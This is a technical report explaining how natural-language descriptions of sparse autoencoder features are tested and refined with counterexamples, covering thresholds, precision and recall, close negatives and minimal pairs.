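# Counterexample-guided refinement of natural-language feature explanations

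## The loop and where it comes from

Counterexample-guided refinement describes in ordinary words what a part of an AI model responds to, and corrects the description by testing it. A language model writes a short description of the texts that activate an internal feature of another model. A second component looks for texts that contradict the description, and the language model revises it. The cycle repeats until the search finds no more counterexamples or the budget runs out. The method comes from program synthesis, the branch of computer science in which software writes programs to meet a stated requirement. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, have been adapting it since 2023.

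### Features and how to measure them

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state, which it passes to the next layer. Interpreting single neurons, the units inside a layer, often fails because many are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several unrelated kinds of input. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a combination of neurons.

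A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the hidden states to pull these combinations apart. Its encoder turns a hidden state *h* into a far longer list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds *h* from that list. In the common form given in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(h))\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{enc}(h)\rVert_1\right]$$

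The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises large entries in the long list, so training favours rebuilding each hidden state from a few active entries. The coefficient λ sets how much reconstruction quality to trade for this sparsity. A more direct method keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero, as *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) does when evaluating SAEs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) studied SAEs whose lists had between 16,000 and 262,000 entries, with fewer than about 60 non-zero at a time.

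Each entry in the long list is a feature. To measure one, a researcher runs a text through the model, applies the encoder to each token's hidden state at the right layer, and reads off the entry. This number is the feature's activation on that token. The feature fires on a token when its activation exceeds a stated threshold, often zero, and on a passage when it fires on at least one token there. Anyone with the same weights and text will get the same activations, apart from rounding.

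The number doesn't come with a name, so a person or a program has to look at the passages and say what they have in common.

### One-shot explanations and their scores

When there are hundreds of thousands of features, another language model does that job. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne call Delphi the current standard tool. Delphi is an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI, and Paulo and colleagues released it with their paper.

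Delphi first records activations over a large sample of text (10 million tokens of web data in the paper). For each feature, it then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature fired, puts marks around the firing tokens, and lists the strength of each activation underneath. It then prompts a language model (Llama 3.1 70B in the main experiments) for a short description of the pattern. The model writes this one-shot explanation in a single pass, without testing or revising it. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at about $200 per million features.

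Two scores then measure how well the explanation, used as a classifier, separates passages where the feature fires from passages where it doesn't.

- **Detection** gives a language model the explanation and a shuffled batch of five passages, and asks which of them activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing** works on tokens. Each passage arrives with some tokens highlighted, and the model has to say whether the highlights are right. In an earlier version of the pipeline, which EleutherAI described in July 2024, the wrong highlights were randomly chosen tokens on which the feature had stayed silent.

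Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, so guessing gives about 0.5. Randomly assigned explanations had a median score of 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection. Delphi's explanations had medians of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and human-written explanations for a smaller set of features did about as well (0.75 and 0.74). Delphi's explanations are clearly informative, but for the typical feature about a quarter of the passages are still misclassified.

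### Why one pass goes wrong

EleutherAI illustrates the two basic failures with a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad and produces false alarms, where it predicts firing but the feature doesn't fire. The explanation "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow and produces misses, such as "won't stop", where the feature fires although the explanation predicts it won't.

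Narrow explanations tend to come from the choice of examples. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found the top tenths of a feature's activation range easier to interpret than the lower ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that lower-quantile activations make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier. A description written only from the strongest activations therefore covers a small part of the feature that is easier to interpret than the rest.

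Paulo and colleagues show this happening. For one feature, the strongest examples led to an explanation about buffers, things that separate or protect. Examples drawn from the whole range led to a second explanation that also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Detection accuracy was 0.74 for the first explanation and 0.93 for the second.

Broader sampling does not always fix this, and for another feature in the same paper it made the explanation worse. The strongest examples produced a sensible explanation about food and leftovers, with a detection accuracy of 0.89, while examples from the whole range produced a vague one about prepositions and articles, with an accuracy of 0.54. Across 500-odd features, the choice of sampling changes the median scores by only a few hundredths. No fixed method of picking examples suits every feature. This seems to me the best reason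 for a loop, because a counterexample is chosen after the explanation exists, to test that explanation in particular.

Broad explanations have a different cause, which is a lack of near misses. Delphi's standard prompt contains only passages on which the feature fired, so it doesn't show where the pattern ends. Scoring has the same weakness because its silent passages are random text. If "stop" appears in one passage out of 400, a hundred random passages contain an average of 0.25 passages with the word, so the explanation "the word *stop*" loses almost nothing for being too broad. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that because most features fire on less than 0.1% of the data, random text can't show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a certain context. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also identify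 excessive breadth as a persistent fault of automatic explanations.

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's explanations for 50 features of a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, by hand, and judged 19 of them failures. Seven had the wrong breadth, seven described inputs when the feature was about the model's next word, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. These are two people's judgements against their own criteria, on one layer of one model. A search for contradicting inputs applies most directly to the nine of the 50 explanations that had the wrong breadth or were factually wrong.

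### Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) is a standard method in program synthesis. A learner proposes a candidate program, and an oracle looks for an input on which the candidate violates the specification. If the oracle finds one, the learner adds it to its examples and proposes a new candidate that fits them all. For example, if the program should return the larger of two numbers, the input (1, 2) is a counterexample to the candidate "return the first number".

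Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia (2021), in *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles*, write the underlying problem as ∃*f* ∀*x* φ, which means finding a program *f* such that the correctness condition φ holds for every input *x*. CEGIS splits the two quantifiers between a learner, which looks for an *f* that satisfies φ on the inputs collected so far, and an oracle, which checks whether that *f* satisfies φ on every input.

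In a small case, the learner must find the interval 7–12 among the 210 possible intervals of whole numbers from 1 to 20. It starts with one positive example, 10, which leaves 110 intervals. To form a candidate, it lists the positions that the examples still allow for each end of the interval and picks the middle one, rounding down. The oracle then returns any number that is in the candidate or the target but not in both.

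| Round | Candidate | Counterexample | Kind | Intervals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–15 | 14 | false alarm | 40 |
| 2 | 5–11 | 12 | miss | 20 |
| 3 | 5–12 | 6 | false alarm | 8 |
| 4 | 8–12 | 7 | miss | 2 |
| 5 | 7–12 | none | | |

By contrast, a one-shot learner that sees 9, 10 and 11, all from the middle of the target, has to choose among the ninety intervals that contain them.

By the last round, after four counterexamples, both 7–12 and 7–13 fit everything the learner has, since 13 never came up. The learner happened to pick the right one. The oracle proves it is right by comparing candidate and target on all 20 numbers and finding no disagreement.

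Some oracles can miss counterexamples. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) distinguishes two queries a learner can make. A correctness query always returns a counterexample if the candidate is wrong. A counterexample query returns one only if the oracle can find it, so an empty answer doesn't prove the candidate correct. In the rest of this report, a verifier is sound if every counterexample it reports is real, and complete if it finds one whenever one exists. The oracle in the table is both, so the loop must end if there are finitely many candidates. Convergence is harder to establish for richer sets of candidates.

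### From programs to features

The problem for a feature has the same shape:

$$\exists E\ \forall x:\ \mathrm{covers}(E, x) = \mathrm{fires}(x)$$

Here *E* is an explanation and *x* a text. The learner becomes the proposer, the language model that writes and revises explanations. The candidate program becomes the explanation, and the 210 intervals become the hypothesis class, the set of explanations the proposer could give. The oracle becomes the verifier, which has three parts, one for each remaining piece of the formula:

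- the **finder** chooses or writes a text *x* meant to contradict the explanation;
- the **reader** decides whether the explanation covers that text;
- the **measurement** runs the text through the model and records whether the feature fires.

Suppose the first explanation of the earlier "stop" feature is "the word *stop*". The finder writes "The bus stop is closed." The reader judges that the explanation covers this sentence, but the feature doesn't fire, so the result is a false alarm. The proposer narrows the explanation to "*stop* after *don't*". The finder then tries "The rain won't stop." The reader judges that the new explanation doesn't cover this sentence, but the feature fires, so the result is a miss.

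The analogy breaks in two places. One is that no formal specification exists. For Jha and Seshia an explicit specification is a key difference between formal synthesis and ordinary machine learning, and it is what allows a solver to derive a counterexample or prove that there is none. The model's weights do fix the feature's activation on every text, but that function is far too large for such solvers. Trying every text is hopeless too: a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>160</sup> passages of 32 tokens. All the verifier can do is run the feature on one text after another. The nearest formal relative is the setting of Polgreen and colleagues, where an oracle may be a black box, too complex to analyse but still possible to execute. (Their prototype solver is also called Delphi, with no connection to EleutherAI's.)

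The other break is that natural language has no fixed meaning for a solver to check. A solver can verify that 14 lies between 5 and 15, but people can disagree about whether a sentence fits an English description. Delphi explained one feature of Gemma 2 9B as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", often in a formal tone. The feature fires on a sentence beginning "This is needed because Magento", but the language model used for scoring classified that sentence as not fitting the explanation. The same explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. A refinement loop would count a result like that as a miss, and it's hard to tell whether the explanation or the scoring model is at fault.

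In *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) quote a suggestion by Huang and colleagues that a programming language might be a better medium than English. Because a programming language is stricter, the reader could compute a definite answer from an explanation. But fewer people could read the explanations, and some patterns, such as sarcasm, are hard to code.

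The proposer, finder and reader may all be language models, and they may all share a mistaken idea of the feature, but their agreement doesn't change the feature's measured activation on a given text. The loop differs from setups in which one language model only criticises another's prose, because one side of every comparison is a recorded activation.

### The revision step of 2023

The idea is older than Delphi. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. They gave GPT-4 texts that strongly activated a neuron, and it wrote an explanation. A second copy, the simulator, used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. Explaining from the strongest examples goes back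 at least this far. The team used them because, according to Atkinson and Feucht, it found that they worked better than random ones.

In a post of the same title, OpenAI said that the vast majority of the explanations scored badly. It counted just over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. Explanations were already known to be too broad, and the paper's list of contributions credits Leo Gao with noticing this first.

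The team's remedy was a revision step that followed the order of CEGIS. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own explanation, the researchers measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 revised the explanation based on the results. Scores rose, but the post gives no figure for the gain. It lists revision first among three changes that helped, along with using a larger explainer and changing the activation function of the model under study. Because the score came from using GPT-4 as the simulator, the gain means that the revised explanations helped GPT-4 predict activations better, but it does not establish that they were true. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treated the project's explanations as claims that a neuron fires on all and only the texts about a concept, and found high error rates even among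 those with the highest confidence.

Delphi then made explanation cheap enough for millions of features, and its standard pipeline had no revision step, probably in large part because of cost. The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne later built to test and refine its hypotheses cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, thousands of times Delphi's $0.0002, though with a different model and at different prices. Counterexamples have since returned in two forms. Ma and colleagues combine an iterative tree search over explanations with sentences that closely resemble activating ones but do not activate the feature. Delphi's documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, now describes similar "hard negatives" and an explainer that sees non-activating passages next to activating ones. Delphi chooses these passages for their similarity to the activating text, before there is any explanation to refute.

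## Stating an explanation so that it can be refuted

A loop can correct an explanation only if some text could contradict it, and "this feature is about stopping" is too loose for that. If the feature stays silent on "The bus stop is closed", a defender can reply that it needn't fire on every such sentence. If it fires on a recipe for marmalade, the defender can say that the activation was too weak to count, that nobody writes recipes like that, or that only one stray comma set it off. To rule out these replies, a researcher has to fix four things before the search begins:

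- the domain *D*, meaning the set of texts the claim is about;
- the threshold τ above which an activation counts as firing;
- the unit, which is either a single token or a whole passage;
- the direction, meaning whether the feature fires on *all* the texts that fit the explanation, *only* on those texts, or both.

For passages, write *a<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) for the feature's activation on token *t* of text *x*. Then

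$$y(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \max_t a_t(x) > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad c(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the explanation covers } x\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A counterexample is any *x* in *D* with *c*(*x*) ≠ *y*(*x*). A false alarm (*c* = 1, *y* = 0) refutes "all", and a miss (*c* = 0, *y* = 1) refutes "only". A useful claim needs both halves because either is easy to satisfy alone. The explanation "any text" never produces a miss, and an explanation that covers only one known activating sentence never produces a false alarm.

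### Domain and unit

The choice of domain *D* can determine whether an explanation is refuted. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that looked "dead" because a public database held no text that activated them, and built prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses in the model's output. These prompts activated 62% of the features trained on the model's main hidden state and 9% of those trained on the output of its MLP layers. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was a start-of-text marker and one other token. Such a prompt refutes the explanation "this feature never fires" if *D* includes arbitrary strings, but not if *D* is limited to the database's corpus.

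Even "web text" may be too loose a domain. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored features of two models on four corpora and measured how consistent each feature's scores were across them. A value of 1 means that all the variation comes from stable differences between features, and a value near 0 means that almost none does. Detection reached 0.15 on the small model Pythia-160M and 0.41 on the larger Apertus-8B. Some of this inconsistency is legitimate, since a feature may respond to patterns found mainly in code. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, both collections of general web text. The paper's reporting checklist therefore includes the corpus's name, size and domain, but not the firing threshold.

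When the unit is a passage, taking the maximum activation over its tokens lets one token determine the whole passage's value. Gur-Arieh and colleagues defend this by arguing that a feature may reasonably fire on a single token and nowhere else. But some errors then go undetected. Suppose one feature fires on "stop" after "don't", and another fires on whatever token follows "don't stop". Unless a passage ends at "stop", both features fire on the same passages, so only a claim about tokens can distinguish them.

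Token-level claims are more precise, but fuzzing, the usual way to score them, is unreliable. When van der Ben and colleagues merely paraphrased the explanations, fuzzing scored 0.24 and 0.27 on the same scale, while detection scored 0.82 and 0.93. Simulation, which also works on tokens, scored 0.86 and 0.93, so the problem seems to be fuzzing rather than working at the token level.

### Counting false alarms and misses

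Suppose a researcher tests an explanation on 1,000 passages, with these results:

| | Feature fires | Feature stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation covers the passage | 30 | 20 (false alarms) |
| Explanation doesn't cover it | 10 (misses) | 940 |

Precision is the share of covered passages on which the feature fires, here 30/50 = 0.60. Recall is the share of firing passages that the explanation covers, here 30/40 = 0.75. False alarms lower precision and misses lower recall, so "all and only" holds on these passages exactly when both equal 1. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, here 60/90 ≈ 0.67. Plain accuracy is a poor measure for features that rarely fire. This explanation gets 97% of the passages right, but one that covered nothing would get 96%.

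*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a toy example to show why neither precision nor recall is enough alone. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a "pets" neuron fires on the first three. The explanation "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67, while "animal" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. A common test asks people whether an explanation fits a neuron's strongest inputs. This measures only recall, so it can't distinguish "pet" from "animal".

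Studies also differ in what they call precision and recall. Some treat the neuron as a classifier for the concept, whereas the definitions above treat the explanation as a predictor of the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this swaps precision and recall, so a paper's "high precision" may mean that the explanation misses few of the neuron's activations, which is high recall here.

### The tests of 2023

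In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues applied the "all and only" standard to GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's own evaluation. To look for false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and write a sentence containing each one. To look for misses, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them.

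The explanations had a mean precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56, while explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday".

These explanations came from the top of OpenAI's ranking, yet OpenAI's score had a correlation of only 0.1 with F1. The correlation was low because OpenAI scored each neuron on five texts with top activations and five random ones, and five random texts almost never expose an explanation that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues later measured this bias on neurons in vision and language models. They doubled the number of inputs in each correct concept by adding random ones, which should lower any sensible score. The correlation score fell for 99.9% of neurons when they sampled test inputs uniformly, but for only 60% when half of the test inputs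 were top activations.

Some explanations were too vague to test. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers a question mark. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's dataset contained the phrase "related to", as in "pizza and related food items", which might mean toppings or all Italian food. Huang's team left ambiguous sentences out of its test sets, so the error rates are cleaner but provide little information about texts where *c*(*x*) has no agreed value.

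A second test in the same paper checks whether the model uses the neuron in the way the explanation suggests. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. The researchers overwrite the neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. On every task except numbers, overwriting neurons chosen by their explanations changed the model's answers about as often as overwriting neurons chosen at random. Overwriting a single neuron never had the expected effect on any task. This may be partly because single neurons are the wrong unit to explain, so the result doesn't carry over directly to features of sparse autoencoders.

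### Moving the threshold

A change of threshold can turn a passing explanation into a failing one with no change to the feature or the wording. Take the explanation "mentions of ice or frost" and eight invented passages:

| Passage | Covered | Activation | τ = 0 | τ = 3 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice covered the lake. | yes | 8.2 | | | |
| Frost killed the tomatoes. | yes | 6.9 | | | |
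| She slipped on the ice. | yes | 5.6 | | | |
| He put ice in the glass. | yes | 3.7 | | | false alarm |
| Snow closed the road. | no | 2.4 | miss | | |
| The soup went cold. | no | 1.1 | miss | | |
| Milk keeps in the fridge. | no | 0.4 | miss | | |
| The train left at noon. | no | 0 | | | |

At τ = 3 the explanation is perfect. At τ = 0 its recall drops to 4/7, and the misses suggest broadening it to "cold things". At τ = 5 its precision drops to 3/4, and the false alarm suggests narrowing it to "ice and frost outdoors".

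The activation threshold τ has no standard value. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) uses 15 and describes this as a trade-off between the number of interpretable features and their quality. It adds that an architecture combining several layers probably needs a lower value. A high threshold also limits the claim to strong activations, which are easier to describe. This is legitimate as long as the threshold is stated with the claim. Without a principled value, it is sensible to fix τ before the search and also report the verdict at one or two other values.

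Another option is to avoid the threshold and compare graded activations. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well different scores ranked correct explanations above wrong ones for neurons whose function they already knew. Correlation, which uses the full activations, reached 0.88 out of 1, and F1 reached 0.81. They suggest that cutting activations into two classes loses information, and that no single cut-off works well for all neurons. But correlation has a serious drawback for a refinement loop, because it is computed over a whole dataset and no single text can refute it. Finding a graded counterexample still requires a threshold for how large a gap between predicted and measured activation counts as an error.

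*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a different graded measure. A language model reads the explanation and writes one set of texts that should activate the feature and another that shouldn't, and the score is the difference between the two sets' average maximum activations. The paper treats a large difference as evidence of sharp boundaries. This interpretation seems too generous, because "dog" would score very well for the pets neuron if the second set contained bears but no cats. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed a random half of a correct concept's inputs, a similar difference in means fell for only about 60% of neurons. Binary firing seems better for finding counterexamples, with a graded score alongside it to show how much the threshold matters.

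### One sentence or several parts

When a polysemantic feature fires on both river banks and insurance, any explanation that names only one topic will have misses. Oikarinen and colleagues treat such a feature as an OR of concepts, so an explanation naming only one concept is too specific. The natural remedy is to use a disjunction, "river banks or insurance", which covers a text if either part does.

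Ma and colleagues replace the single sentence with a structured format made of components, partly because earlier explanations ignored polysemanticity. They report that this format and their tree-based explainer improve explanation quality. In a refinement loop, if the components are alternatives, the proposer can trace a false alarm to the component that covered the text and repair only that one. A miss means that no component covered the text.

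But a disjunction can also be extended to cover any miss, because the proposer can add the missed text as one more alternative. If it does this every round, after twenty rounds the explanation is a list of past counterexamples that fits everything seen so far but predicts little about new text. A limit on the number of alternatives, fixed in advance like the threshold, keeps the explanation refutable.

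The wording of each part can be stricter too. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines a small language for describing features with exact strings, variants of a word, contexts, alternatives, and categories such as colours. The "stop" feature from earlier becomes `([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`, which leaves almost nothing to interpret. On features of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, these descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary English. Their median length was 41 characters, against 139 and 55 for two methods that write in English. Stricter wording therefore need not reduce accuracy, but some descriptions still require judgement, because a language model has to decide whether "rust" belongs to the category of colours.

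### Claims about inputs and claims about outputs

So far the claim has been about which texts make a feature fire, but a feature also has an effect once it fires. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe a feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder's vector determines whether the feature fires on a given hidden state, and the decoder's vector is what the feature then adds to that state. An explanation drawn from activating texts describes when the feature fires and leaves open what would change if someone switched it off.

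The tokens that activate a feature can differ widely from the ones it promotes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model whose decoder promotes "hair" and its variants. None of the tokens that activate it most strongly is among the words it promotes, yet amplifying it made the model continue "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess. A feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" but does not steer the text in any sensible way. "This feature is about hair" therefore describes the first feature's output well but not its strongest input tokens. Arad and colleagues found that features rarely score high on both input and output, and that input features are mostly in early layers and output features in late ones.

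Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared by hand descriptions of what activates a feature with descriptions of what it promotes, for 100 features. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, one description was more general than the other or the two complemented each other. One feature in their paper activates on text about business and competition and promotes the idea of war, a combination that makes sense in phrases like "trade war" or "bidding war".

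Claims about a feature's inputs and claims about its outputs need different tests. To test input claims, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The explanation passed if the first five had the higher mean activation. This is far weaker than requiring the feature to activate on all and only the inputs described, because one strong activation among the first five can be enough to pass. To test output claims, they generated text while amplifying the feature, did the same for two random features, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of text matched the explanation. Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, and descriptions based on promoted words usually did better on the output test.

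Output claims therefore require a different kind of counterexample. If the claim is that a feature promotes "hair", a counterexample might be a text on which the feature fires but switching it off leaves the model's score for "hair" unchanged. The *y*(*x*) defined above can't detect such a case, so a loop that measures only activations should produce and revise only input claims.

### One explanation for many features

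An explanation can pass every test on its own feature and still fail to identify it, because it may fit other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, where one feature needs several descriptions. McCann analysed labels that human experts wrote for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, and found only 235 distinct labels. "Plural nouns" alone described 101 features across 18 layers, and 82.1% of features shared their label with at least one other. Identifying one feature among 722 takes 9.5 bits of information, but the labels provide 6.65 on average, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven features.

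If one explanation is exactly right for two features, then *c*(*x*) equals *y*(*x*) for both on every text in *D*, so the two features fire on the same texts. They may still sit in different layers or have different effects on the output, but no test of which texts they fire on can tell them apart. If two features with the same explanation fire on different texts in *D*, the explanation is wrong about at least one of them, and a counterexample exists.

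The experts' notes suggest that many collisions are of this refutable kind. One "plural nouns" feature fires in "algebra contexts" and another in "scientific contexts", so a plural noun in a love letter should be a false alarm for both explanations. Ordinary detection scoring picks silent passages at random, so it would rarely find such a false alarm.

McCann proposes testing an explanation against a feature's neighbours, the features that fire on the most similar sets of texts. For each neighbour, the test pairs a text on which only the target feature fires with one on which only the neighbour fires. A judge model then picks the text that fits the explanation better. An explanation such as "plural nouns" would score about 0.5, no better than guessing, if it fits both features equally well. With eight neighbours and four pairs each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection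 score. EleutherAI had already used neighbouring features, chosen by decoder-vector similarity, to check whether explanations were precise enough in 2024.

McCann hasn't run the new test, and the collision figures come from human labels averaging three words. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide more, but they might collide less if collisions are counted by identical wording, as in this study, because longer sentences rarely match word for word. A test on texts would also detect explanations that say the same thing in different words, which a count of identical labels misses.

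## Searching for counterexamples

Few search methods are good at finding both misses and false alarms. They also differ in how much compute they need. Running a text through the model under study takes little compute, and a single run gives the activations of every feature. Calling a language model to write a text, or to judge whether an explanation covers one, takes more compute, and the result is usually useful for only one feature.

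| Method | Main cost | Mostly finds |
|---|---|---|
| Random corpus text | many runs, shared by all features | both, but rarely |
| Weak and middling activations | reader calls only | misses |
| Close negatives | a similarity search, then reader calls | false alarms |
| Model-written text | a writing call and a run per text | false alarms |
| Minimal pairs | an editing call, a run and a reader call per pair | both |
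| Paraphrases | the same as minimal pairs | false alarms |
| Token injection | runs only | misses |
| Whole vocabulary in templates | many runs, shared by all features | misses, and false alarms about single words |

### Searching existing text

Suppose a feature fires on one passage in 1,000, and its explanation covers three quarters of those passages. A miss then occurs about once in 4,000 random passages. Finding it takes fairly little work, because the reader only has to judge the four or so passages on which the feature fired. False alarms, where the explanation covers a passage but the feature doesn't fire, are harder to find this way. The activations don't show which passages the explanation covers, so the reader would have to judge nearly all 4,000. A keyword search can narrow them down if the explanation is "the word *stop*", but not if it is "sarcasm". Unlike the other methods,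 random sampling doesn't favor passages likely to produce errors, so the share of errors in the sample estimates the share in the whole domain.

The first step of the pipeline already collects passages with weak and middling activations. These are a natural place to look for misses, since one-shot explanations rely on the strongest activations. The explanation about buffers, for example, would fail on the first passage about Buffy. This search can't find false alarms, because every passage in it activates the feature. The weakest activations are also noisy, and a loop that treats each of them as a miss may broaden a good explanation to fit the noise.

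Ma and colleagues test explanations on close negatives, which are passages chosen because they resemble activating ones but do not activate the feature. They report that close negatives falsify explanations more effectively, and that scoring with them exposes biases in existing interpretability methods. McCann describes the main bias as a recall bias, meaning that ordinary detection scoring hardly penalises explanations that are too broad.

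A small calculation shows how this bias can skew a refinement loop. Suppose we test three explanations of the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The test uses 100 activating passages, half with "don't" and half with "won't", and 100 non-activating passages, which are either random or close negatives. As before, one in 400 random passages contains "stop". The close negatives all contain it, in phrases like "bus stop".

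| Explanation | Accuracy with random negatives | Accuracy with close negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "the word *stop*" | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| "*stop* after *don't*" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A loop that used random negatives would rank the first explanation, which is far too broad, above the second, which is only slightly too narrow. With close negatives, the second ranks higher.

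*AtomEx* (2026) shows how large the gap can be, though for images. It explains a vision model's decisions about a class with a simple scorecard, and checks whether the scorecard rejects the images the model rejects. For beagles, the scorecard rejected only 33.5% of images of lookalike breeds such as bassets and foxhounds, though the model itself classified few of them as beagles. Over twenty randomly chosen classes, it rejected 65.3% of the lookalikes on average, compared with 96 to 100% of all other negatives.

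Even a small error rate on silent inputs matters when the feature is rare. If an explanation covers every firing passage and wrongly covers 1% of the silent ones, a balanced test with 100 silent passages will show about one error. But if the feature fires on 0.1% of all text, the explanation's precision is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09$$

so the feature is silent on ten out of every eleven passages that the explanation covers. *AtomEx* extrapolates to the same 9% for beagles at that frequency.

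Close negatives can't reveal misses, and their usefulness depends on how closeness is measured. A similarity search based on topic may return "Please don't wait here" instead of "The bus stop is closed", and the explanation "the word *stop*" will survive. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses feature similarity instead. Its harder negatives are passages where the target feature is inactive but a feature with a similar decoder vector fires. It tests each description on up to 50 of these and on 50 random passages where the target feature is inactive, and reports the two scores separately. This seems right, because a researcher can make a pooled score almost as low as they like by adding harder passages, which makes it a poor measure of how often the explanation fails on ordinary text.

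### Writing and editing text

A language model can also write test passages that fit the explanation. Any passage that does not activate the feature is a false alarm. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public database of features, had labeled as instructions for web development. Texts written from that description produced zero activation. A narrower explanation named the programming language Dart and objects such as `package:flutter`. Texts written from it activated the feature more strongly than Neuronpedia's recorded maximum, so generated texts can include inputs that a corpus lacks.

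Misses are much harder to write on demand, because the explanation doesn't indicate what else activates the feature. For example, "days of the week" gives no reason to try "Philadelphia". The finder needs some information from the activations, and even then it will only try the kinds of input it tends to generate, which is a problem if the proposer has the same tendencies.

Model-written text also has a recognisable style. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) studies this in text retrieval, where developers train search systems on documents that look relevant but aren't. Documents mined from a corpus are limited to what the corpus contains, while documents written by a language model have quirks of style that the search system learns to detect instead of judging relevance. Something similar could happen in a refinement loop. A feature that fires on "don't stop" in hurried forum posts might not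 fire on a model's sentence simply because the sentence is tidier, and the loop would then narrow the explanation for the wrong reason. A sensible check is to have the same model imitate passages known to activate the feature. If the feature doesn't fire on the imitations either, style is a likely cause.

Minimal pairs control for style more tightly. The finder takes a passage that activates the feature, changes one thing, and measures the activation again. Suppose the explanation is "*stop* after *don't*" and the starting passage is "They don't stop here." If the finder changes "don't" to "won't" and the feature still fires, the new sentence is a miss. If it changes "here" to "in Leeds" and the feature stops firing, the new sentence is a false alarm and shows which word made the difference. The retrieval paper's remedy works on the same principle. A language model breaks relevance into requirements,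 then writes a document that violates a specific one but keeps the topic. This beat both mined negatives and plain generated ones. But minimal pairs stay close to known activating passages, so a small edit to a sentence about river banks won't reveal that the feature also fires on insurance.

A paraphrase changes the wording of an activating passage and keeps its meaning. If the explanation is about meaning, it predicts that the feature will activate on the paraphrase, and the paraphrase is a false alarm if the feature doesn't. The test is fair only for explanations about meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, gives the general rule that a control must preserve whatever the claim says should stay the same, and notes that a feature that responds to a word need not activate when that word is replaced. If a feature explained as "*stop*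 after *don't*" activates on "don't stop" but not on "keep going", this isn't evidence against the explanation, because the explanation doesn't cover the new text.

### Tokens without their context

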